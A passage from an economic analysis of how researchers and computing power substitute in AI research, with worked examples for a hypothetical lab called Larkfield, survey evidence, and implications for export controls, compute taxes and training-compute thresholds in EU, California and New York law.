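Anthropic's third-quarter accounts give some idea of how much this could matter. If its $5 billion of short-term compute cost double the long-term price, valuing all its compute at the short-term price lowers staff's share of the combined total from the recorded 15% to about 10%. The earlier figure of 19%, which values all of it at the long-term price, is better for comparing quarters, but the short-term price better reflects what extra compute was worth to Anthropic, because the short-term chips were the last it bought.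 The bias reverses if a company commits to more chips than it turns out to need, since the last of them are then worth less than their price.

Some pay buys things other than this year's research. A large package may secure several years of future work, or may be mainly to keep someone from joining a rival. Accounts don't separate these payments from ordinary pay, so the labor share overstates what staff add to current research. If such payments made up a quarter of Larkfield's research payroll, excluding them would lower its labor share to 13%. Companies can also reserve chips for future use or to keep them from rivals, which would offset some of this bias.

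Stock that a company granted before its value rose pushes the recorded labor share below labor's output elasticity. The accounts keep the stock's old value, but a company deciding whether to hire another researcher considers what a new hire costs today. If new hires at Larkfield cost $900,000 each while the recorded average is still $600,000, valuing all its researchers at the new hires' cost gives an elasticity of 23%. The current value of early employees' stock would also be the wrong price to use, because the company would not offer an ordinary new hire that much.

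### How strongly does hiring respond to pay?

People often assume that a company whose staff are a small part of its costs will not care much about what they cost. The Hicks–Marshall rule shows when that is true. It gives the percentage by which a company or industry reduces an input when the input's price rises by 1%:

(1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the input's cost share and η is the elasticity of demand for the product, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. A research division's product is research, so η measures how much less research the company does when research gets more expensive.

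The rule's first term covers substitution. When researchers' pay rises 1%, Larkfield raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent, and the cost shares determine how much of that comes from cutting staff and how much from adding chips. Because 1% more compute adds five times as much research as 1% more staff, Larkfield can keep its output steady by cutting staff by five-sixths of σ percent and adding one-sixth of σ percent more compute. A smaller labor share therefore makes the cut in staff larger.

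The second term is the scale effect. A 1% pay rise increases costs by s percent, where s is labor's share of costs (Oreopoulos, 2004, *Labor Economics Notes for 14.661*). In a competitive market, the product's price eventually rises by the same percentage. Sales then fall by s × η percent, and so does the need for staff. This effect is weaker when labor's share is small.

The table combines the two parts. It gives the percentage fall in research staff after a 1% pay rise.

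| | Labor share 10% | Labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution hard, product demand elastic (σ = 0.5, η = 2) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Both equal (σ = 1, η = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Substitution easy, product demand inelastic (σ = 2, η = 0.5) | 1.85 | 1.55 |

A small share goes with a weak response only when η is larger than σ. Marshall stated the rule without this condition. In his example, even a 50% raise for plasterers would add very little to the cost of a house, so builders would hardly cut back. The example works because he assumed that plasterers have no good substitute, which makes σ close to zero. Hicks added the condition later, and *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) describes the debate that followed as very confused. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) found a slip in Hicks's derivation. The formula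 above doesn't depend on that derivation, because Hamermesh proves it independently, using the company's cost function.

For AI companies, η depends on how many of them face higher researcher pay. If only one does, it can't raise its prices much without losing customers to rivals, so η is high. If pay rises everywhere, rivals' prices go up too and η is lower. Companies that are racing each other may also be unwilling to cut research even if it becomes much more expensive, which would lower η further. In that case, demand for researchers could respond strongly to their pay when labor's share of costs is small, provided that compute can replace researchers fairly easily.

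The right share depends on the product as well. It is 17% if Larkfield's product is research, but 7.5% if it is AI services, because the cost of services includes serving customers. The rule also assumes that the company can buy more of the other input at a steady price. When chips are scarce, Larkfield can't replace staff with compute as freely, so it responds less than the formula implies.

### Why a falling share doesn't show that compute replaces researchers

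The labor share can fall as compute gets cheaper even when a company's chips and researchers are complements, so these figures alone don't show that companies are using chips in place of people.

Suppose that over a few years the price of a computing operation halves while pay for Larkfield's researchers stays the same. The company keeps its 1,000 researchers and buys four times as many operations. Its R&D compute bill doubles to $6,000 million, and the labor share falls from 17% to 9%.

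Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, give an equation that shows what might be behind this. Let B be the productivity of a researcher, A the productivity of a unit of compute, and r the price of compute:

labor share ÷ compute share = [(w/B) ÷ (r/A)]^(1−σ)

At Larkfield, the left side has halved and w/r has doubled. If A and B haven't changed, σ must be 2, so compute and researchers are substitutes. But if better coding tools have made researchers eight times as productive relative to compute, the bracket has fallen to a quarter of its old value and σ is 0.5. In that case the inputs are complements, and the labor share fell because each researcher now does so much more work that the company needs more chips for each one. Economists call a change that raises one input's productivity more than another's biased technical change.

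Both explanations fit the same pay, prices and quantities and, given a suitable overall rate of progress, the same research output. But if Larkfield now lost nine-tenths of its researchers, its research output would fall by about 12% under the first explanation and 45% under the second.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved the general result, which Oberfield and Raval summarize as showing that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone is not enough to recover the elasticity. Grossman and Oberfield compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities when supply and demand are both shifting.

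Many economists get around this problem by assuming that the bias follows a steady trend. As Grossman and Oberfield point out, this assumes the problem away, because nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to find conditions under which σ and the bias can be estimated together. But *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* tried a similar model on Canadian data, and the data did not determine either well.

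A more convincing approach uses a change in pay or chip prices that is unrelated to how productive people or chips are. For factories, Grossman and Oberfield cite work that uses shifts in local labor supply, such as when an area becomes a nicer place to live. For AI companies, a sudden change in visa rules or an accident at a chip factory might work. Whitfill and Wu had no such change in their data on four AI companies, and they warn that differences in productivity may bias their estimates.

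Their work also shows that the answer depends on how one measures compute. Suppose Larkfield's best models now take four times as many operations to train. If we measure its compute by the number of experiments it can run at the size of its best models, compute hasn't grown, and each experiment costs twice as much as before. Larkfield uses as many researchers and experiments as it did before, even though researchers have become cheaper relative to experiments, so σ is zero on this measure if there is no biased technical change. When Whitfill and Wu counted operations in real data, the fall in the wage share made compute and researchers look like substitutes, but when they counted large experiments, the two looked like complements.

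## Can computing power and researchers replace each other?

Computing power and researchers can replace each other to some extent, but nobody has measured this well. The main direct estimate for AI companies gives opposite conclusions depending on how compute is counted, and the surveys of AI researchers are tiny. An elasticity of substitution between about 0.5 and 1.5 fits most of this evidence, so compute and researchers could be either complements or substitutes.

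### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. The more a company raises its compute per employee in response, the easier substitution must be. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 came from DeepMind. They compared each company only with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

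The data are rough. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Average pay came from DeepMind's accounts for most years and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. The other pay figures were estimated from salaries in job postings and on pay websites, assuming that salary was 40% of total pay. Compute prices are based on rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.

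Research compute was the hardest quantity to observe. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In Denain and Wu's figures, by contrast, R&D compute outside the final runs was three to nine times as large as the final runs. Part of the difference may come from what OpenAI counts as training. The estimated elasticity wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were off by the same amount every year, but it would if the true ratio drifted over time.

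Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in operations. They then measured it in frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training that year. They assumed that researchers need to test methods at close to full size, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. This version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a company needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

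The results differ because models grew faster than the price of a computing operation fell, so frontier experiments became more expensive. In both versions, spending shifted from researcher pay toward compute. This shift looks like substitution of compute for researchers if compute was getting cheaper, but like dependence on compute if it was getting more expensive.

The assumed ratio causes a particular problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company has enough compute for exactly a third of a frontier experiment every year, and only headcount varies. The estimate of −0.10 then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had slightly more employees when pay was high relative to the price of compute, which is weak evidence that researchers and experiments can't replace each other.

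Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version is right, adding training compute to it shouldn't change the result, but it does. The assumed ratio weakens this test too, because any error in the training figures also appears in the research figures, and that shared error alone can lower the estimate.

Their other checks gave these elasticities, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Sample or method | Counting operations | Counting frontier experiments |
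|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe all of these estimates as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. There is good reason to adjust compute prices, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. The effective price of compute has therefore fallen more than rental rates have, so the same rise in compute per employee implies a lower elasticity. The estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1.

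The last row uses local wages to try to account for differences in productivity. Local wages should affect what a company pays its researchers without affecting how productive they are. That may not hold where AI companies themselves push up wages.

No better estimate had appeared by late 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They say it remains unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, which is where the two versions differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves experimental compute out of its model but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labor.

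An experiment would be more convincing than another regression. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both staff and compute, perhaps replacing some staff with AI systems to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

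Doubling the staff is probably too small a change for that survey to work. In the earlier Larkfield example, where labor's share is 17%, doubling the staff raised research output by 9% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 14% if it is 2, and few managers could judge the difference. Ten times the staff would raise output by 18% or 85%, so managers' answers about a tenfold increase would reveal much more about the elasticity.

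### What researchers expect

AI researchers have answered questions about larger changes, though only informally. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports two polls on how fast people's own research would go with different amounts of compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer for ten times the compute was a speedup of between 1.2 and 2 times. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median was 1.18 times. They were also asked how much their overall research progress would slow with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%.

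Losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as one would expect if compute and researchers are complements. A CES function with constant returns that fits both Slack medians has an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. But its output elasticity for compute is only 12%, while compute makes up roughly 70% to 85% of combined spending on staff and compute in the company accounts.

This conflict remains at any plausible elasticity of substitution. If Larkfield lost nine-tenths of its compute, it would keep 12% of its research output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17% at 1.5. The loss is smaller if doubling all inputs less than doubles research output. If combined effort is raised to the power of 0.6, as in the earlier example, Larkfield would keep about 32% at an elasticity of 1.

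The people in the poll may also need less compute than those who train frontier models. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that frontier researchers would work at 40% of their current speed, not 60%. Similarly, researchers who had surveyed academics said in an AIhub interview that people with little compute had already chosen fields and projects that don't need much. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a company whose projects need a lot.

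Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) considered the opposite change, a huge increase in labor. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each person, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labor, while its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewees thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

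We can calculate an elasticity from these answers once we know labor's share. In the table, we treat the 900-fold increase as 900 times the staff and assume constant returns. The middle row uses the average that Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate from the interviews.

| Speedup from 900 times the labor | Elasticity if labor's share is 17% | Elasticity if labor's share is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.85 | 0.67 |
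| 5 times | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 20 times | 1.65 | 1.21 |

The interviewees were estimating overall AI progress, some of which comes from larger training runs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average to isolate software progress. A tenfold speedup would put the elasticity between about 1.05 and 1.35. The answers aren't very stable. When the same people separately estimated the gains from better debugging, better priorities and so on, their estimates multiplied to a speedup of about 14 times, compared with the 5 times they gave directly.

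Better researchers may help more than additional ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. If that is roughly right, skill can make up for a lot of compute, but the survey doesn't show how much a company would gain by hiring more people who are only as skilled as its current staff.

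### Do the best methods need large runs?

Some training methods improve results only in large models. If most progress comes from such methods, even a large number of researchers may never find them without much compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

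The compute savings from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, grew with scale. In the researchers' experiments, the Transformer needed about one-eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and estimated that the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

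Josephson (2025) similarly concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. His team tested three improvements that work at any scale on a smaller version of GPT-2, and together they gave a 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models. However, he relied partly on published work to decide which methods depend on scale.

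A method that helps large models most can still be discovered in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's advantage grow with size among models of under 30 million parameters. They already knew which design to test, unlike the researchers who first looked for something better than an LSTM. But once someone has the idea, a series of cheap runs at increasing sizes can show that it is worth testing in a bigger one.

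Small runs can also mislead researchers. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 for how much extra data a larger model needs, and later researchers found that it was wrong, partly because it was based on models that were too small. The mistake mattered mostly at larger scales. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training with human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

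Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing so quickly. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have put more effort into methods that work at the scale they had. So this research shows that past progress relied on growing compute, but it doesn't estimate the elasticity.

### How much can better judgment save?

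The argument that computing power and researchers are complements is that researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it works, which takes chips and time. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. In that situation, hiring more researchers would mostly add to the backlog.

However, additional researchers might also improve the selection of experiments waiting to run. Another interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better could save much of the compute. More staff could also monitor runs and stop failing ones early. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit further improvement. Eliminating bugs would save little compute in the largest runs,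 because developers usually find most bugs at smaller scales first.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a stronger argument for substitution. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so research increases the supply of experiments, the input that is supposed to be scarce. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier count, because the frontier moves too. But according to the essay, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, and progress in algorithms hasn't slowed.

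Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than a few years ago. This is a good reason to think compute still matters. But it also suggests that the absolute amount of compute matters, rather than the amount relative to the largest model, which favors counting operations over frontier experiments.

The Forethought essay also infers the elasticity from how much research could plausibly speed up. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, there is a limit to how much research can speed up, even with unlimited labor. An estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing would put the limit at about 6 times today's pace. The essay considers any limit below 10 times implausible and settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

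This calculation gives labor half the weight in research, far more than its share of costs. If labor's weight were Larkfield's 17% instead, an elasticity of 0.83 would limit the speedup to 2.5 times, and a limit of at least 10 times would require an elasticity of about 0.93 or more. So anyone who finds low limits implausible has to believe either that the elasticity is very close to 1, or higher than 1, or that labor matters much more than its cost share suggests.

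*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also uses a thought experiment to argue that labor matters when compute is fixed. Imagine a company with a normal amount of compute but one-fifth as many employees, who work 50 times more slowly. The paper argues that if this company would make much less progress, then having far more researchers who work much faster should produce much more progress than today.

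The first half is convincing, but the second doesn't necessarily follow. If compute and researchers are complements, losing staff hurts much more than gaining staff helps. Companies may already be close to the point where extra staff stop being useful, because they wouldn't pay for people who had no compute to work with.

### Which elasticities to use

An elasticity of substitution near zero is hard to defend. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a labor share of 17%, 900 times the labor would make research only 1.2 times as fast, a smaller speedup than any of the interviewees expected. The only estimates near zero come from the version in which the number of frontier experiments never changes. An elasticity of 2.58 would make research about 55 times as fast, well above the highest interviewee answer. That elasticity estimate falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

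That leaves a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.5, with values between 0.7 and 1.2 seeming most likely. The lower half fits changes over a few months, when projects and methods are mostly fixed. Over several years, researchers can move to work that makes better use of whatever is plentiful, so the upper half fits better.

The choice of elasticity matters little for some questions and a lot for others. If Larkfield lost half its compute, its research output would fall by 43% to 45% anywhere in this range. With 100 times as much research labor and the same compute, its output would rise by 20% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than quadruple at 1.5.

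## Does a large payroll weaken regulation through computing power?

A large payroll weakens compute rules somewhat, but not enough to make them ineffective. If a government halved a company's compute and the company kept the same staff, research output would fall to about 55% of its old level if labor were 15% of research costs, and to 68% if labor were 45%. Rules that apply only to models above a certain size have a more serious weakness, since most research compute doesn't count toward the limit and good researchers can train a capable model with less compute.

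### Why regulators target chips

Compute governance means influencing AI development through access to chips, reporting of compute use, or limits on that use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make compute easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few companies supply it. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces.

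The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates talent medium on three and low on quantifiability, since nobody has a good way to measure how much talent a company has. Privacy and freedom of association also limit what governments may do to researchers.

None of the four properties depends on compute's share of costs. A data center that draws 100 megawatts is just as visible if the company renting it spends half its budget on salaries. Governments already control some inputs to dangerous technologies, regardless of what those inputs cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates certain chemicals because people can make weapons from them.

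These properties can weaken for other reasons. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of US export controls, says that the officials who wrote the early rules underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It also reports that Huawei released a phone in 2023 with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models run in it.

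Researcher pay's share of costs matters once a rule has reduced a company's compute, because it helps determine how much research the company can still do.

### How much research survives a cut

Suppose a company keeps all its researchers but only a fraction k of its research compute. With labor share s and the CES function from earlier, its remaining research output is

[s + (1−s) × k^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When the elasticity of substitution is 1, this becomes k^(1−s). With half the compute and a labor share of 15%, it gives 0.5^0.85, or 55%.

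The table uses labor shares of 15%, from Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, and 45%, the upper limit for OpenAI's research staff in 2025.

| Compute lost | Elasticity of substitution | Output left, labor share 15% | Output left, labor share 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 54% | 65% |
| 50% | 1 | 55% | 68% |
| 50% | 2 | 56% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12% | 17% |
| 90% | 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% | 39% |

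When compute falls by half, tripling the labor share reduces the loss of output by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips hardly matters. The elasticity matters much more when compute falls by 90%, especially if the labor share is high. A government planning a moderate cut can therefore predict the effect fairly well without knowing how easily researchers can replace chips.

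A rule that freezes a company's computing power can soon leave it with far less than it had planned. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a government froze the computing power of a company that had planned to keep growing at that rate, the company would have half of what it had planned after six months and a tenth after 20 months.

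The table assumes constant returns to scale. If combined research effort is instead raised to the power of 0.6, as in an earlier example, halving compute leaves 70% of output at a labor share of 15% and 80% at 45% (both with an elasticity of 1). At a labor share of 15%, using the 0.6 exponent raises the remaining output about as much as tripling the labor share would under constant returns.

The company could also hire more people with the money it no longer spends on chips. Losing half its R&D compute would save Larkfield $1.5 billion, enough to hire 2,500 more researchers at current pay. With an elasticity of 1, its output would then be 69% of the old level, compared with 56% without the extra hiring. But Larkfield may not find 2,500 suitable people at that pay.

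### Taxes on compute

A tax on compute affects research by raising compute's price, so its effect depends on compute's share of research costs. A 20% tax on Larkfield's R&D compute would cost $600 million a year if Larkfield kept buying the same amount, which equals its research payroll. If Larkfield instead kept its research budget at $3,600 million and the elasticity was 1, its research output would fall by 14%. With a labor share of 45%, the same tax would reduce output by 10%.

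Larkfield might decide to spend more instead. By the Hicks–Marshall rule, the fall in its compute use depends on how easily it can substitute staff for compute and on how much research it is willing to give up. Leading developers seem willing to give up very little. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in 2026 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic's own demand was the likely cause. A price rise caused by their own demand is a poor test of how they would respond to a tax, but both companies kept expanding at prices that had risen by more than a 20% tax would add.

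The supply of chips also limits what a tax can do. Sastry and colleagues describe that supply as inelastic, because new factories and the machines for them take years to build. If chipmakers can't change their output quickly, a tax on all AI chips will mostly reduce their profits, and customers will use nearly as many chips as before. A tax on frontier developers alone would affect those developers more, because other buyers could take the chips they gave up.

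### Limits on quantity

Export controls limit how much compute a company can get, no matter how much it will pay. This is close to the situation in the table, except that the company can choose which of its activities lose compute.

If a limit halved Larkfield's total compute spending to $2,700 million, the company could stop serving customers and use all its remaining compute for R&D. Its R&D compute would then fall by only 10%, from $3,000 million, and its research output by about 8%. But it would lose most of its revenue, so it would probably move only some of the chips from serving customers to R&D. Smaller developers can shift a smaller share of their compute this way. Serving customers took only about a fifth of MiniMax's compute spending in 2025 and a twentieth of Z.ai's, so halving their compute would have reduced research compute by at least 37% at MiniMax and 48% at Z.ai.

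A large payroll may also give a restricted company more reason to get around the limit. After a 90% cut in compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and compute, an extra chip adds 1.4 times as much research as before if the labor share is 15%, and 2.8 times as much if it is 45%. A company with a larger payroll has many researchers short of compute, so it would pay a higher premium for chips smuggled in or rented abroad.

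For years, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover the same chips when a Chinese company rented them through the cloud, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provided such compute have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,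 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 25% utilization for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold for a frontier model in the leading US state laws. The export rule therefore applies to much less compute than those laws do.

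Limits on one group of buyers can also make chips cheaper for others. A photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 as $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 some weeks later, a fall of 7%. The article is about Asian data centers looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price could have fallen for other reasons, but if lost Chinese demand was the cause, the rule made compute slightly cheaper for competitors elsewhere.

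### Thresholds for single models

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It does not raise the price of compute or limit the quantity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks. The National Law Review reports that the EU's 2026 package of delays left these duties on their original schedule.

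California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward this total. A developer of such a model must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act defines a frontier model the same way. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also adopted California's revenue test, and enforcement starts in January 2027.

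At the central prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million and one of 10^25 about $22 million. Larkfield's $300 million final run would use about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed the thresholds in all three laws. But that run is only a tenth of Larkfield's R&D compute, and Denain and Wu also found low final-run shares. The EU's count is broader than the American one because the Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data. General experiments probably don't count under any of these laws, though a company may learn more from them than from any single run.

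Skilled researchers can also reduce the compute that does count. If Larkfield's staff halved the compute needed to train the same model, its final run would take about 0.67 × 10^26 operations. The model would be just as capable and Larkfield would still spend $3 billion a year on R&D compute, but the model would no longer count as a frontier model under California or New York law. The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in two and a half years.

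The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

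Companies are unlikely to hire researchers just to get below a threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, little more than 1% of the cost of a 10^26 run. Efficiency saves far more than the penalties, so companies would pursue it without any regulation, and some models will drop below the threshold as a side effect.

Copying can have the same effect. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and needs less compute because someone else has already paid for much of the research. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition no longer mentions them. The EU is also lenient toward companies that build on someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take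 on a provider's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Denain and Wu looked for signs of such copying in company spending. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, so its final runs should use a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

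A threshold based on a company's total R&D compute would cover the experiments and be harder to escape by making one model more efficient. California's revenue test is a crude step toward regulating companies rather than models, but a well-funded lab with few customers could stay below the $500 million cutoff. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

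### Chinese developers under chip controls

Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips than their American rivals, so their results offer some evidence on how far skill can make up for missing compute. In the best-known case, DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

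The V3 run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. This shows that a skilled team can complete a final run with relatively little compute. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show how much compute the team used to learn how to do this.

A more recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. However, Z.ai has also been working on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. If better design could fully replace scale, Z.ai would have little reason to build a model four times as large.

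The strongest evidence that compute still matters comes from Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The Business Times reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. If each release takes the same amount of research, the longer gap would mean that Moonshot's research speed had fallen by at least half.

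We can compare this forecast with the cost shares. If labor's share of costs at Moonshot is 25%, as at MiniMax, losing half its compute would cut Moonshot's research output to about 59% of its current level, and the interval would grow from six months to about ten. To double the interval, Moonshot would have to lose roughly 57% to 63% of its compute, depending on the elasticity. If less than that is overseas, the forecast suggests that compute matters more than its cost share implies. That would not be surprising, since cost shares understate the importance of chips when chips are scarce. A release also needs a large final run, which extra researchers can't speed up much once it has started.

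People disagree about why Chinese developers have done so well. One explanation is that chip controls mostly forced their engineers to become more efficient. Another is that they had more access to chips than the controls were supposed to allow. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using restricted Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weak evidence of how well skilled staff can replace chips. The US has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticizes these sales for adding to the country's supply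 of high-end chips.

By late 2026 most reports described Chinese developers as struggling. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes this to the chip rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Z.ai among the developers with stalled flagship models. The two causes are hard to separate. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one of The Business Times' sources attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation, but also thinks the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

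The first reading explains DeepSeek's cheap final run, but the companies' own plans suggest that compute is still a serious constraint. Moonshot's forecast is less reliable than a measured slowdown would be, because it comes from unnamed people and the company might gain from exaggerating the harm. Existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to get their licenses, so the rule's full effect on release dates won't be visible before then.

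### When AI does the research

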